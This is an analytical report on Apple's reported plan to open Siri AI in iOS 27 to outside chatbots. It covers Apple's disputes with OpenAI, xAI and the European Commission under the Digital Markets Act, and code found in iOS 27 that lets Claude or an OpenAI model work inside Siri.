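Gurman was still confident that the feature would arrive, but he was much less specific about when. In March, he had expected an announcement on June 8. Now he wrote, "I have no doubt it'll still arrive at some point." 9to5Mac's introduction told readers to expect the missing features by September, a more definite claim than the sentence it quoted. The failed prediction is a reason to doubt Gurman's knowledge of Apple's schedule. It is weaker evidence against the system's existence, and the menu Mendes found is consistent with Gurman's description.

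### Four possible reasons for the silence

Gurman suggested four reasons why Apple had kept quiet: its campaign against European regulation, the need to draw attention to Siri AI, the risk of a lawsuit from OpenAI, and possible confusion with the Gemini deal. These reasons are speculation, and 9to5Mac and iClarified both presented them as Gurman's suggestions. Apple has not explained the omission.

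Apple was arguing with the European Commission over how far the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU law on large platforms, requires it to open Siri's abilities to rival assistants. The Next Web's *Why Apple built a third-party AI system for Siri* argues that Apple would have struggled to invite other chatbots into Siri while telling regulators that such access was too risky. The timing makes this plausible, since Apple confirmed that week that European iPhones would not get Siri AI at first.

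But the two positions may not conflict. Sending Claude a question about bread is much less intrusive than letting a rival assistant read messages and operate apps. Apple could have defended the first and opposed the second, and it had been passing questions to ChatGPT since 2024. The contradiction would have been serious only if Extensions gave outside chatbots access to personal data, which none of the reports established. Still, Apple may not have wanted to explain the difference to regulators during a dispute.

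**Attention for Siri AI.** Apple had spent two years trying to deliver a better Siri and built much of its keynote around the result. According to The Next Web's summary of Gurman's first test, the assistant worked but was slow, buggy and about six months behind the leading chatbots. If Apple had shown Claude and Gemini in the same menu, reviewers would have immediately compared their answers with Siri's.

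People could already compare Siri with ChatGPT, which remained in the Siri app. But Apple left ChatGPT out of its press releases, which supports Gurman's suggestion, because it means the company was quiet about the outside chatbot it already had as well as the ones it might add. Privacy may also have been a reason. Apple called Siri "the world's most private digital assistant" in its release, and it would have had to qualify that claim if it had introduced other companies' chatbots alongside it.

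Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI was considering legal action over the 2024 partnership, possibly starting with a notice accusing Apple of breaching the contract. Announcing on stage that ChatGPT would lose its special position could have made the dispute worse. Tom's Guide thought Apple would not want a major lawsuit to overshadow its big AI relaunch.

This explanation is less convincing as an account of Apple's legal risk. OpenAI's reported complaint was that Apple had made ChatGPT hard to find, and The Next Web observed that a menu of chatbots might make it more prominent. Federighi had also told the 2024 keynote audience that other models would follow, so the idea could not have surprised OpenAI. Gurman himself reported that Apple was discussing the new system with OpenAI at the time. Apple seems more likely to have wanted to avoid bad publicity in June than to have feared that the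 announcement itself would break the contract.

If Apple had also announced that people could send questions from Siri to the Gemini app, where Google's own privacy policy applies, many would have confused the app with the Google technology that helped run Siri AI. Apple already had to explain that Google did not receive people's Siri AI requests. Federighi told reporters the same day that requests were "never accessible to anyone", according to Bloomberg. Even specialists found the arrangement hard to follow. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on June 8 that Apple could run the Gemini-based model on its own Private Cloud Compute, then updated the post to add that these models were running in Google's data centers, under Apple's protections (Willison 2026, quoting Apple's security team).

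Concerns about attention and confusion could justify leaving Extensions out of the keynote, but they don't explain well why Apple also left it out of the technical documentation, which few customers read. Chatbot makers would have needed instructions to update their apps, and Apple normally gives developers the tools for its fall releases in June, as it did in 2026 for the LanguageModel protocol. If Apple still planned to launch Extensions in September, it was either preparing the feature privately with a few large companies, which fits the talks Gurman described, or leaving chatbot makers very little time.

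Gurman's list also leaves out a simpler possibility, that Extensions wasn't ready. Tom's Guide raised this possibility in general terms for all the features missing from the keynote. A working menu in internal software would not rule that out, because Apple still had to settle the entitlement and the other companies had to finish their side. Apple also held back a customizable Camera app that Gurman had expected. He believed it was waiting for the iPhone 18 Pro in the fall, but Extensions had no new hardware to wait for. Of Gurman's four reasons, only the disputes with the European Commission and OpenAI seemed likely to last beyond the summer.

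## The disputes with OpenAI, xAI and the European Commission

Apple's disputes with OpenAI and the European Commission outlasted the summer. Elon Musk's company xAI had also filed an antitrust suit against Apple and OpenAI in August 2025, which ended for Apple on September 14, 2026, but continued against OpenAI. All three disputes concerned the terms on which outside AI companies could reach iPhone owners, though none was about Extensions. The xAI case also made some terms of Apple's 2024 contract with OpenAI public.

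### OpenAI's complaint about its place in Siri

By May 2026, OpenAI was considering legal action over the ChatGPT handoff, and its lawyers were working with an outside firm, according to The Next Web's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. One option was a breach-of-contract notice, which would put OpenAI's complaint on record without starting a lawsuit.

OpenAI had expected the deal to bring in billions of dollars from subscriptions. At $20 a month, earning $1 billion a year requires about 4.2 million subscribers, or about 6 million if they all pay through the App Store and Apple keeps 30 percent. OpenAI blamed Apple for the shortfall, complaining that people had to ask for ChatGPT by name and that Siri showed the answers in cramped windows.

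The first complaint, at least as reported, is overstated, because Siri could also suggest ChatGPT on its own. But Apple decided when Siri did so, which left OpenAI with little control over how many questions it received.

Extensions might not have resolved OpenAI's complaint. If Tom's Guide was right that users would always have to specify a chatbot, the requirement OpenAI disliked would have applied to every company in the system.

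### What OpenAI told the court in September

OpenAI first commented publicly on the partnership's results in a filing in the xAI case that became public on September 23, 2026. According to 凤凰网's *关系是这样破裂的？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Financial Times* report on the filing, OpenAI hoped in 2024 for a "halo effect" from Apple's brand and for new subscribers among Apple Intelligence users. A month after the launch, it thought the feature was off to a slow start and lowered its forecast of weekly users. TechRadar's *OpenAI admits ChatGPT in Siri was ‘dramatically underperforming’* quotes OpenAI as saying that when xAI sued in August 2025, "it was clear that Apple's integration of ChatGPT was dramatically underperforming".

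MacDailyNews' *OpenAI says Apple’s ChatGPT integration 'dramatically underperformed'* (2026) attributes the underperformance partly to ChatGPT being off by default and taking several steps to turn on. TechRadar's headline also quotes "Apple Intelligence saw minimal usage", which suggests the problem went beyond ChatGPT's settings.

Homola (2026) pointed out in *Propadák jako alibi?* that the public version of the filing hides the key figures. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many people used the feature or how much revenue it produced. "Dramatically underperforming" compares the result with OpenAI's own forecast, and if that forecast was very high, the feature could have fallen far short of it and still had millions of users.

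OpenAI also had a reason to stress the failure, since a feature that few people used is unlikely to have shut competitors out of the market. Homola's title, which means "A flop as an alibi?", makes the same point. But OpenAI says it lowered its forecast in January 2025, seven months before xAI sued. If its internal records support that date, it did not invent its disappointment for the court.

The filing shows that OpenAI asked for two years of exclusivity and Apple refused, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI визнала слабкий попит на ChatGPT в інтеграції із Siri* (2026). The agreement allowed Apple to add other products with similar functions. 凤凰网 reported that OpenAI's executives worried Apple would quickly find another AI partner.

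ChatGPT was therefore exclusive only in practice, although Gurman described it in March as Apple's exclusive outside partner. Adding Claude or Gemini would not by itself have broken the agreement as OpenAI described it, which is another reason to doubt that Apple stayed silent in June because it feared a contract claim. OpenAI could still have complained about how Apple presented ChatGPT.

The filing also mentions talks between Apple and OpenAI in March 2026, the month of Gurman's report. OpenAI's public version leaves out parts of that discussion. The talks could equally have been about Extensions, OpenAI's dissatisfaction or Apple's new arrangement with Google.

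OpenAI's experience is a reason to doubt that Extensions would have earned Apple much in commissions. People who had already installed a chatbot's app might have used it through Siri more often than those who had found a switch in Settings, but many would already have been paying for it.

### Apple's trade-secret suit

On July 10, 2026, Apple sued OpenAI in federal court in California. ABC News' *Apple files lawsuit accusing ChatGPT maker OpenAI of stealing trade secrets* (2026) describes Apple's claim that former employees took confidential information to help OpenAI build its own hardware. Apple also sued two of those employees: Tang Tan, now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, and Chang Liu, an engineer who joined OpenAI earlier that year. Apple alleged a "coordinated pattern of misconduct at an institutional level".

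OpenAI replied in a blog post. Heisler (2026), in *OpenAI Fires Back At Apple Over Trade Secret Lawsuit*, thought the company seemed more concerned with saving face than with answering the serious allegations. By October, OpenAI was making a similar accusation. In the latest reported step in the case, it told the judge that a former employee had taken files about an unreleased AI product to Apple, and asked for time to investigate and possibly file counterclaims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*.

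The suit concerns devices, so its outcome would not decide which chatbots appear in Siri, though it could affect Extensions indirectly. Apple accused OpenAI of theft less than a month after Gurman reported that the two companies were discussing the new system, and the accusation is unlikely to have helped those talks. But the lawsuit did not end the existing arrangement, and ChatGPT stayed in Siri when Apple released iOS 27.

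### xAI's claim that Apple shut out other chatbots

xAI makes the Grok chatbot and is now called SpaceXAI. It sued together with X Corp, which runs the social network X. Both companies belong to Musk's SpaceX, and they sought billions of dollars from Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Fort Worth, Texas.

X and xAI accused Apple and OpenAI of conspiring to monopolize the markets for smartphones and AI chatbots. They argued that building ChatGPT into Apple Intelligence strengthened OpenAI and limited competition from other chatbots (Katz, 2026, *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*). Siri could pass iPhone users' harder questions to ChatGPT but not to Grok. X and xAI also challenged how Apple presented rival apps, including Grok, in the App Store.

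According to *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed* (Constantin, 2026), Apple and OpenAI denied xAI's claims and said their arrangement had never been exclusive. OpenAI called the case part of a pattern of harassment by Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left. In its September filing, OpenAI also said its market share had been falling while Google, Anthropic, Meta and Grok gained users.

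The contract's wording supports the defendants on exclusivity, but antitrust law can also consider an agreement's practical effect, and ChatGPT had been the only outside chatbot in Siri for eight months when xAI sued. OpenAI's stronger argument is that few people used the feature. If so, rivals lost little by being absent from it. The fall in OpenAI's market share is less persuasive, since that share might have fallen further without Apple's help.

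On September 14, 2026, Musk's companies asked Judge Mark Pittman to dismiss their claims against Apple with prejudice, which prevents the companies from filing those claims again. Apple did not object, and Pittman agreed the same day. The parties did not disclose their terms.

OpenAI then filed an emergency motion to see the settlement. Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple* reported OpenAI's argument that the terms might undermine the remaining claims against it. Pittman read the agreement in private and denied the motion. According to MacDailyNews' *Judge blocks OpenAI from seeing Apple’s confidential settlement* (2026), he found it did not contain "information relevant to the issues to be decided at summary judgment or trial". OpenAI planned to seek summary judgment, which would decide the case without a trial. The court had discussed a trial in January 2027.

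If Apple had opened Siri to every chatbot, xAI would have found it much harder to argue that Apple was still excluding Grok, though it could have sought damages for the period when ChatGPT was the only chatbot available in Siri. Apple could also have used the entitlement requirement to choose which companies to admit, and Gurman did not name xAI among those in the talks. If Apple had admitted OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Grok, xAI might have had a clearer example of exclusion than the original deal with OpenAI.

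There is no evidence that Apple settled by promising Grok a place in Siri. Pittman's ruling is slight evidence against this, because such a promise might have seemed relevant to a case about access. The evidence is only slight because the court's task was to judge past conduct. The remaining case puts little direct pressure on Apple, because OpenAI is the only defendant left and cannot open Siri to anyone.

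### Why Apple kept Siri AI off European iPhones

Article 6(7) of the EU's Digital Markets Act requires large platforms designated as "gatekeepers" to let other companies use the same operating system hardware and software features that their own services use. The European Commission says this lets outside companies compete on equal terms. Il Sole 24 Ore explained that the access must also be free.

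If Apple launched Siri AI on European iPhones, companies with competing assistants could therefore demand the same access to messages, the screen and other apps. Apple has this obligation because the Commission designated iOS and iPadOS. The Commission has not designated Siri, although virtual assistants are one of the ten kinds of service the law can cover. European broadcasters asked it in March 2026 to designate assistants including Siri, but as of September it had never designated any virtual assistant, according to Constantin.

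Apple argued that the European reading of the law would force it to give any assistant extensive access to personal data and control over installed apps. In a statement on June 8, Apple (2026) said it had designed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, through which other assistants could "safely access the same features and capabilities as Siri AI". Apple proposed to launch Siri AI in the EU and introduce the intermediary gradually over 18 months.

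Apple's statement gives little detail about how the agent would work. Suppose, for example, that someone in Lyon asks a competing assistant to move a dentist's appointment. With direct access, the assistant might read the calendar and change the entry itself. With the agent as intermediary, it would presumably ask Apple's software to make the change and would not see the rest of the calendar.

Apple said the Commission had rejected this plan and all of Apple's other proposals. The company gave no date for Siri AI on European iPhones and iPads.

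The Commission disputed that account. "The decision not to allow Siri AI is Apple's and Apple's only," a spokesperson said (Euronews, 2026). In the Commission's view, the law allowed Apple to introduce new products but not to close the market to others. The spokesperson said Apple had failed to develop a solution that met EU privacy and security standards and had simply asked for an exemption. According to 界面's *欧盟回应苹果Siri AI争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the Commission's response, Apple wanted the exemption to last at least 18 months.

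Apple and the Commission may have been describing the same proposal. Apple presented the 18 months as time to introduce the Trusted System Agent safely, while the Commission saw a period in which Siri AI could have had abilities that competing assistants still lacked. A head start that long could matter a great deal in a market where new models appear every few months.

Apple's plan to launch its own assistant before the agent was complete also explains the Commission's objection better than any flaw in the agent itself. A good agent might have met the law's requirements once it was complete. In its quoted statements, the Commission does not say whether it would have accepted the design without the delay. The correspondence might answer that question, but the Commission's competition department refused the public request for it titled *DMA compliance assessment of Apple's "Siri AI"*.

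Apple's Tim Cook and Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, spoke by video call on June 30. Siri AI remained blocked, according to *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The Commission has since given Google detailed instructions on opening Android to competing AI assistants. According to Wolters Kluwer, the 32-page decision sets out measures that Google must put in place by 2027. The decision does not bind Apple, but it makes the Commission seem less likely to accept much narrower access on the iPhone.

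In August, *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) found that the account on a Commission Q&A page was still rather different from Apple's. Neither side had reported an agreement by early December 2026.

### Receiving a question or controlling a phone

Whether Apple was being inconsistent, as The Next Web suggested, depends on what each arrangement would have let an outside company see and do.

| Arrangement | What the outside company would receive | What it could do on the device |
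|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT handoff | The question, attachments the user approves and some device information | Supply an answer for Siri to show |
| Extensions, as reported | The question; the reports do not establish whether it would receive personal context | Answer questions and generate text or images; any power to act in other apps is unclear |
| Direct access under the DMA, as Apple describes it | Extensive personal data | Control installed apps |
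| Trusted System Agent, as Apple proposed it | Information passed on by an intermediary | Use the same features as Siri AI through the intermediary |

A chatbot can answer questions without anything like the direct access Apple objected to, so Apple's positions would conflict only if Extensions gave chatbots similar access. That remains possible because the March Settings message used the word "agents", though the May wording implies less access.

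The same distinction means Extensions would probably not have satisfied the Commission. Article 6(7) requires Apple to give rivals access to the same features as its own services. If Siri AI could rearrange a user's appointments while Claude could only answer questions, the two would not be competing on equal terms.

Apple's safety argument has another weakness. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* points out that Apple still planned to launch Siri AI on European Macs, where outside software already has much more freedom. The reason may be legal, since the Commission has not designated macOS. Withholding Siri AI from iPhones and iPads would then be a decision about regulation as much as safety. Apple could reply that the iPhone's tighter restrictions help protect its owners, and that it does not want to bring the Mac's risks to the phone.

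Apple may have been more worried about control. Entitlements would have let it keep deciding which chatbots to allow. The Commission's spokesperson objected to that kind of power, saying of Apple, "It is not for them to decide who gets to innovate in Europe". If Apple had announced a menu of approved chatbots the same week, the Commission could easily have cited it as an example.

That might have been a good reason to leave Extensions out of the keynote, but it doesn't explain why Apple also held the feature back in the United States, where the DMA does not apply. Apple was already leaving European iPhones out of the Siri AI launch, and it could have done the same with Extensions.

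## Support for outside chatbots found in iOS 27's code

On September 13, 2026, with Apple still silent about Extensions, a developer known as pdfu posted videos of Claude and an OpenAI model working inside Siri AI. The developer had found two interfaces in iOS 27 and macOS 27 that make this possible. Model Delegation lets people send requests to Claude through Siri, as they already do with ChatGPT. With Inference Providing, people still talk to Siri AI, but another company's model replaces the server model that normally runs it.

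Both interfaces belong to private frameworks, the parts of an operating system that Apple keeps for its own software. AppleInsider's *Siri AI is built to be replaceable by Claude or ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the code was in the latest test versions. Apple released macOS 27 the day after pdfu's post, according to MacRumors' *Apple Seeds First macOS Golden Gate 27.2 Beta to Developers* (2026). TechSpot's *A hidden feature suggests Apple might let you replace Siri* (2026) says the feature was also in the finished systems, but people could not use it.

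The press coverage mostly repeats one piece of evidence. MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) reported pdfu's findings on September 14, and articles in Polish and Japanese drew on that report. But pdfu named the interfaces and showed them running, and the software was soon on ordinary people's devices, so other developers could look for the same code.

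### Model Delegation: asking Claude through Siri

Model Delegation is part of App Intents, Apple's framework for connecting apps to Siri. Kolacz (2026) gives the fullest account of the demonstration in *Czy Siri AI można całkowicie zastąpić przez Claude'a lub ChatGPT?*, an article for the Polish magazine iMagazine. In the demonstration, the user opens the "Search or Ask" bar on a Mac and picks Claude from the "Ask…" menu. In June, Mendes had found only Siri and ChatGPT in the same menu in the Siri app.

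With the Claude extension turned on, the user tells Siri to ask Claude to create a reminder. Claude interprets the request and passes it back to Siri AI, which adds the reminder to Apple's Reminders app.

Siri can set reminders without help, so the example has little practical use. It matters because the outside chatbot's reply leads to an action on the device, whereas in the ChatGPT handoff Siri only shows the answer. If someone said, "Ask Claude to remind me to feed my sourdough starter tomorrow morning," Claude would work out the task and the time, and Siri AI would create the reminder. Claude would not need to open Reminders or see what else was on the list.

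Kolacz infers that Claude hands a task back whenever it needs one of Apple's system functions. TechSpot attributes this to privacy concerns about system apps. A single reminder isn't enough to confirm either claim as a general rule, but the demonstration shows that an outside chatbot could complete a task in an Apple app without controlling the app itself. The division of work resembles Apple's proposed Trusted System Agent, though the two may not share any code.

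In the other request, the user asks in a Siri app conversation for a CSV file, a simple table format that spreadsheet programs can open, and Claude makes it by itself. Siri AI can't create CSV files, and TechSpot wrote that it can't process certain other file formats either. Claude doesn't need to pass anything back to Siri AI, because making the file requires no access to Apple's apps.

Gurman expected outside chatbots to bring extra abilities to Siri. For example, a user could get a list of expenses as a spreadsheet without leaving the Siri app.

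### Inference Providing: another model behind Siri AI

Inference is the work a trained model does when it responds to a request. Siri AI does some of this on the device and sends harder requests to a larger model on a server. The Inference Providing interface, in a component named Model Manager Services, lets an app supply a different model in place of the server model. In pdfu's demonstration, that model is GPT-5.6 Terra, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Since the interface replaces only the server model, Siri AI could presumably still handle simple requests on the device without sending them to GPT-5.6 Terra.

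A model that runs an assistant needs information about what the assistant can do. Apple's software therefore gives GPT-5.6 Terra the instructions that Siri AI uses to plan its work, along with tool definitions that describe the actions available on the device and the information each one requires. A definition for sending a message, for instance, might specify a recipient and some text. To use a tool, the model sends back a request in the required format, and Apple's software performs the action and returns the result.

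In the demonstration, the user asks Siri AI to find emails on a certain subject, summarize them and the tasks they contain, and then send a message to someone in the user's contacts. The exchange runs roughly as follows:

1. GPT-5.6 Terra receives the request, Apple's planning instructions and the tool definitions.
2. It asks for a search of the user's email, and Apple's software returns the messages it finds.
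3. It writes the summary and picks out the tasks.
4. It asks for a message to the contact, and Apple's software sends it through the Messages app.
5. It composes a final answer, which Siri AI presents in its own interface and voice.

According to Kolacz, the response also appeared in a log on OpenAI's web platform. That supports pdfu's claim that OpenAI's model generated it.

The log also points to a privacy problem. To summarize the emails, GPT-5.6 Terra had to receive their contents on OpenAI's service, while the user saw and heard only Siri. The separate voices that Bloomberg reported in May might have helped users notice this, but the demonstration used Siri's own voice. If Apple ever offered the option to the public, it would need a way to show people where their email was going, because its privacy assurances about Siri AI could not cover requests that OpenAI's servers answered.

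Lovejoy (2026), in *iOS 27 code shows you may be able to replace Siri AI*, had expected Apple to resist such a replacement on these same privacy and security grounds. When 9to5Mac asked its readers in 2025 whether Apple should let people replace Siri with a chatbot of their choice, two-thirds said yes, absolutely, and only 6 percent were strongly opposed. People who answer a poll on an Apple news site are probably more interested in such options than most iPhone owners.

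### How the findings compare with the March report

The Model Delegation interface lets Claude answer through Siri, as ChatGPT already could. With Inference Providing, GPT-5.6 Terra instead powers Siri itself, in roughly the role that Apple's Gemini-based server model normally has.

| | Model Delegation | Inference Providing |
|---|---|---|
| Who the user is talking to | Claude, after choosing it in Siri or asking for it by name | Siri AI |
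| What the outside model receives | The request; the demonstrations do not establish whether it also gets personal context | The request, Siri AI's planning instructions, tool definitions and the results of tool calls, which can include personal data |
| What it can do on the device | Answer, create a file, or pass a task back to Siri AI | Call system tools, for example to search email or send a message |
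| Match with the March description | Close | Goes well beyond it |

Model Delegation does almost exactly what MacRumors had described in March. Claude made the CSV file in the Siri app, where 9to5Mac had reported that the new system would work. Claude first had to be turned on, which matches the Settings menu Gurman described. The demonstrations provide no evidence about the planned App Store section.

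Nothing in the March coverage corresponds to Inference Providing. Bloomberg's May report came closer but did not suggest that iPhone owners could replace the model that plans Siri AI's actions. Neither of pdfu's demonstrations involved Writing Tools or Image Playground, so they don't confirm the May plan for those features.

The code partly answers the question of personal context, which the March reports left open. If an iPhone owner asks whether there is time to bake before dinner on Saturday, an outside model could look up the dinner through Inference Providing, as long as Apple's tools include the calendar. With Model Delegation, it remains unclear whether Claude would receive any information about the dinner, because Claude could handle both demonstrated requests using only what the user had said.

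Some articles blurred these differences. TechSpot described a Settings area where people could choose a model for writing and image generation, which closely resembles Bloomberg's May report. The posts by pdfu that other outlets quoted don't mention this area, so TechSpot's description isn't independent confirmation that it exists. TechSpot also wrote that Apple had yet to confirm a "tie-up" over GPT-5.6, but a developer's choice of model for a demonstration doesn't indicate a deal between Apple and OpenAI. Kolacz presented the findings as confirming a system Apple had announced in June, but Apple had announced no such system.

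### What the code is evidence for

The findings are good evidence that Apple had built working support for outside chatbots other than ChatGPT. Until September, the main evidence was Gurman's June report that the support existed but its settings were switched off. The demonstrations make his account of the design more credible, but not his predictions about timing.

Kolacz wrote that Apple had not yet opened the Model Delegation entitlement to other companies, which fits Gurman's report that chatbot makers would have to apply for one. Nicolas's *Siri-Unterbau* (2026), on the German site ifun.de, noted that ChatGPT was still the only outside chatbot in the "Ask…" menu in macOS 27. 男子ハック's *新しいSiri、「ChatGPT」や「Claude」に置き換え可能な設計か* (2026), the Japanese account, also said that Apple had announced no public release. The videos do not show that Anthropic had prepared its own app for Siri or that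 OpenAI had agreed to power it.

The new App Intents features that Apple previewed in November expand what Siri AI can do in other companies' apps, according to the announcement quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers*, but they still do not let those companies' chatbots answer in Siri's place.

Lovejoy read the code as a sign that "at least some people" would be able to replace Siri AI. That is possible, but companies also write code for their own tests, for a single region or for plans they later drop.

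Testing is a particularly plausible explanation for Inference Providing. Apple had just rebuilt Siri around models based on Google's technology, and would benefit from being able to compare them with others, or change supplier later, without rebuilding Siri again. Apple could want this without planning to let iPhone owners choose the model. But the interface lets an app supply the model, which seems more than Apple would need to change a model on its own servers. Apple might have wanted that for internal test apps or for outside developers.

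Model Delegation is harder to explain as a test tool, because it gives a chatbot a visible place in Siri's menu. Its purpose could still have been narrower than the March plan's. Apple was reportedly moving ChatGPT to the new system, so the interface might have served only ChatGPT at first.

Kolacz suggested that the Digital Markets Act might have influenced the design. TechSpot went further and wrote that the law requires a choice of AI models, so Apple would eventually have to open Siri. That overstates the obligation, which concerns equal access to system features. Apple had so far met it by withholding Siri AI from European iPhones.

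Inference Providing comes closer than the other interface to that kind of access, because it lets an outside model use Siri AI's own tools. But it might not satisfy a company with a competing assistant, which would presumably want people to use its own product rather than have its model run unseen under Apple's name and voice. The code also appears in macOS, which the Commission has not designated, but this is only weak evidence against a European purpose, since Apple may have used the same code on both systems.

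Apple could also have dropped the plan and left the code in place. The interfaces were complete enough to handle several different kinds of request, so Apple is less likely to have abandoned them early. But Apple could not settle its disputes with OpenAI and the European Commission by getting the code to work.

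## What Apple shipped from September to December 2026

Apple released iOS 27 on September 14, 2026, the day after pdfu posted the videos of Claude working inside Siri AI. It included Siri AI and the Siri app, but ChatGPT was still the only outside chatbot people could use in Siri. Apple had announced no others by December 4, when the newest version in testing was the third beta of iOS 27.3.

### From iOS 27 to the iOS 27.3 beta

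Apple released Siri AI to the public as a beta, at first only in English. In its release announcement, Apple (2026) said French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish would follow in October. Apple released iOS 27.2 on October 26 and announced more languages for Siri AI the same day.

The new assistant is optional on supported iPhones. According to Apple's *Turn on and activate Siri on iPhone*, users tap Try Siri AI (Beta) in Settings to get it and Use Siri Classic to go back to the previous version. iOS 27 therefore has two versions of Siri, which handle ChatGPT differently.

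Apple released the first beta of iOS 27.3 on November 3. MacRumors' *Everything New in the iOS 27.3 Beta* (2026) called it the biggest update since September. The beta let developers begin connecting their apps to Siri AI, but it did not add another chatbot to Siri.

The second beta, in mid-November, gave Siri access to Health data and the full text of a webpage open in Safari. *What's New in iOS 27.3 Beta 2* (Levytam, 2026) also reported daily limits on AI use that depend on a customer's plan for iCloud+, Apple's paid storage subscription.

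Health data would make opening Siri to outside companies more sensitive. In pdfu's Inference Providing demonstration, an OpenAI model received the contents of emails that Siri AI's tools had retrieved. If Apple offered that option to the public and let those tools retrieve health records, an outside company could receive the records too. A chatbot that received only the text of a question, as in the ChatGPT handoff, would learn about someone's health only if the person mentioned it or attached a record.

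Apple released the third beta of iOS 27.3 to developers on November 30, according to MacDailyNews' *What's new in Apple's third betas of iOS 27.3 and iPadOS 27.3* (2026). It fixed a privacy bug in Siri AI. Gizchina's *iOS 27.3 Is Almost Here, and iPhone Duo Owners Win Big* (2026) gave mid-December as the expected release date for the finished update.

As of November 23, Apple's iOS news included no announcement about other chatbots in Siri. This is fairly good evidence that there had been no public launch, since Apple would want customers and chatbot makers to know about one. The betas are weaker evidence about Apple's plans because a launch might not need a new version of iOS. Gurman had reported in June that Apple could switch on the Extensions panel from its servers.

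### The Siri app

The Siri app closely matches Gurman's description. It has a text field, accepts images and files, and lets users open previous conversations, as 9to5Mac's *Siri AI app on iOS 27 lets users easily switch* showed in June. Apple describes it as a place for all of a user's conversations with Siri, including those started on another device. Someone can ask a question aloud on an iPhone and type a follow-up on a Mac.

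Engadget's *How to use the new Siri app in iOS 27*, written during the public beta, says users can search their conversation history, view it as a list or a grid of cards, and pin, rename or delete a conversation. They can keep conversations for 30 days, a year or forever. Siri leaves some short requests, such as setting a timer, out of the history.

The app is part of Siri AI, which needs at least an iPhone 15 Pro or an iPhone 16. iOS 27 itself runs on phones as old as the iPhone 11, so some phones, including the standard iPhone 15, can install iOS 27 but do not get the app. The March reports had left open whether the app would run on every iPhone that supports iOS 27.

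Siri AI also runs on Macs and iPads with an M1 chip or later, the A17 Pro iPad mini, the MacBook Neo and Apple Vision Pro. Apple also listed several recent Apple Watch models, which need a compatible iPhone nearby. The dispute over the Digital Markets Act has kept Siri AI off the iPhone, iPad and Apple Watch in the European Union. Apple is still waiting for regulatory approval in China.

These limits would probably have applied to Extensions too. In pdfu's demonstrations, Claude appeared inside Siri AI, so if Apple had turned on the same system in September, owners of older iPhones and most European customers would have gained nothing from it. The March reports described a feature for iOS 27 as a whole, which suggested a larger audience.

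### ChatGPT answers only when asked

Siri AI never suggests ChatGPT. If an iPhone owner has a home inspection report open in the Files app and says, "Summarize this document," Siri AI handles the request itself. To use ChatGPT, the owner has to choose it from the "Ask…" menu in the Siri app or say something like "Ask ChatGPT to summarize this document," which is similar to an example in Apple's *Use Siri to get answers from ChatGPT on iPhone*.

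The older behavior survives in Siri Classic, as the instructions from Apple show:

| | Siri Classic in iOS 27 | Siri AI |
|---|---|---|
| Can Siri suggest ChatGPT? | Yes | No |
| Can the user ask for ChatGPT by name? | Yes | Yes |
| Can the user turn off confirmation of requests? | Yes | No, the setting is unavailable |
| Are there prompts to set up ChatGPT? | Yes, unless the user turns them off | No |
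| What is the switch called? | Use ChatGPT | Use Extension |

Siri promotes ChatGPT most where Apple's own assistant is least capable. People in the EU can't get Siri AI on their iPhones, but they presumably still see the ChatGPT suggestions if their phones support Apple Intelligence.

MacRumors' *Switch Siri AI for ChatGPT on Your Mac* (2026) described the same change on the Mac and attributed it to an improved Siri that struggles with fewer questions. It also found no setting to make ChatGPT the default, so someone who prefers ChatGPT for everything must ask for it each time or use its own app.

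The new arrangement is worse for OpenAI than the one it complained about in May. OpenAI reportedly complained then that people had to ask for ChatGPT by name. That was overstated at the time, but it is nearly accurate with Siri AI, where the only exception is the "Ask…" menu. OpenAI had also blamed low use partly on ChatGPT being off by default, and the set-up prompts that told people the feature existed are now gone.

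The change benefits users' privacy because Siri AI can't automatically send a question to another company. A person who never mentions or selects ChatGPT sends it nothing. The list of data sent with a request is otherwise the same as in December 2025.

ChatGPT also remains in Writing Tools. OpenAI still tells users to open Compose to have ChatGPT draft or rewrite text. Users can now have Siri write a draft instead, so even there ChatGPT competes with an Apple feature that requires no setup.

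The new Settings labels are slight evidence that Apple plans to add more chatbots. In Siri AI's settings, the user taps Set Up Extensions, selects ChatGPT and turns on Use Extension. Siri Classic's switch names ChatGPT, whereas the label for Siri AI would suit any chatbot. This fits Gurman's account of a panel ready for more entries. But "Extensions" had already been a heading for ChatGPT alone since 2024, and Apple could easily use a general label without planning to add others.

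### Apps that Siri can use

*Siri AI opens to third-party apps in iOS 27.3 beta* (Hardy, 2026) reported that the November 3 beta let developers begin connecting their apps to the new assistant through App Intents. The preview is open to all developers, and Apple plans to accept the resulting apps in the App Store in spring 2027. Coverage of the beta could easily be misread as saying that Extensions had arrived.

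According to MacRumors, Siri can perform actions in apps that support them, such as moving a 2 p.m. meeting to Thursday or adding selected photos to an album. Siri interprets the request, and the app carries it out.

The Claude app makes a useful example because it could take part in either system. Suppose its owner has a long conversation in the app about baking bread. Anthropic could use App Intents to describe an action that opens a saved conversation. The owner then says, "Open my sourdough conversation in Claude," and the request goes through these steps:

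1. Siri AI interprets the request.
2. It finds the action that Anthropic has described and supplies the name of the conversation.
3. The Claude app opens the conversation.

Claude's model has done nothing so far. Apple's assistant understood the request and operated the app, much as it might operate a calendar.

Extensions would let an iPhone owner ask Claude a question, such as why their sourdough keeps collapsing, and Claude would answer instead of Siri. App Intents, by contrast, lets Siri take actions inside Claude's app.

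A chatbot maker might try describing "ask a question" as one of its app's actions, so that Siri AI could send the app a question and receive text in return. Apple might not allow that, and even if it did, the chatbot would not appear in the "Ask…" menu or have a switch under Extensions.

The difference also matters commercially. Each app that adopts App Intents makes Siri AI more useful, and people keep talking to Apple's assistant. Extensions would send some of the most interesting requests to competitors. Apple could want both, but it had a clear reason to open Siri to apps first.

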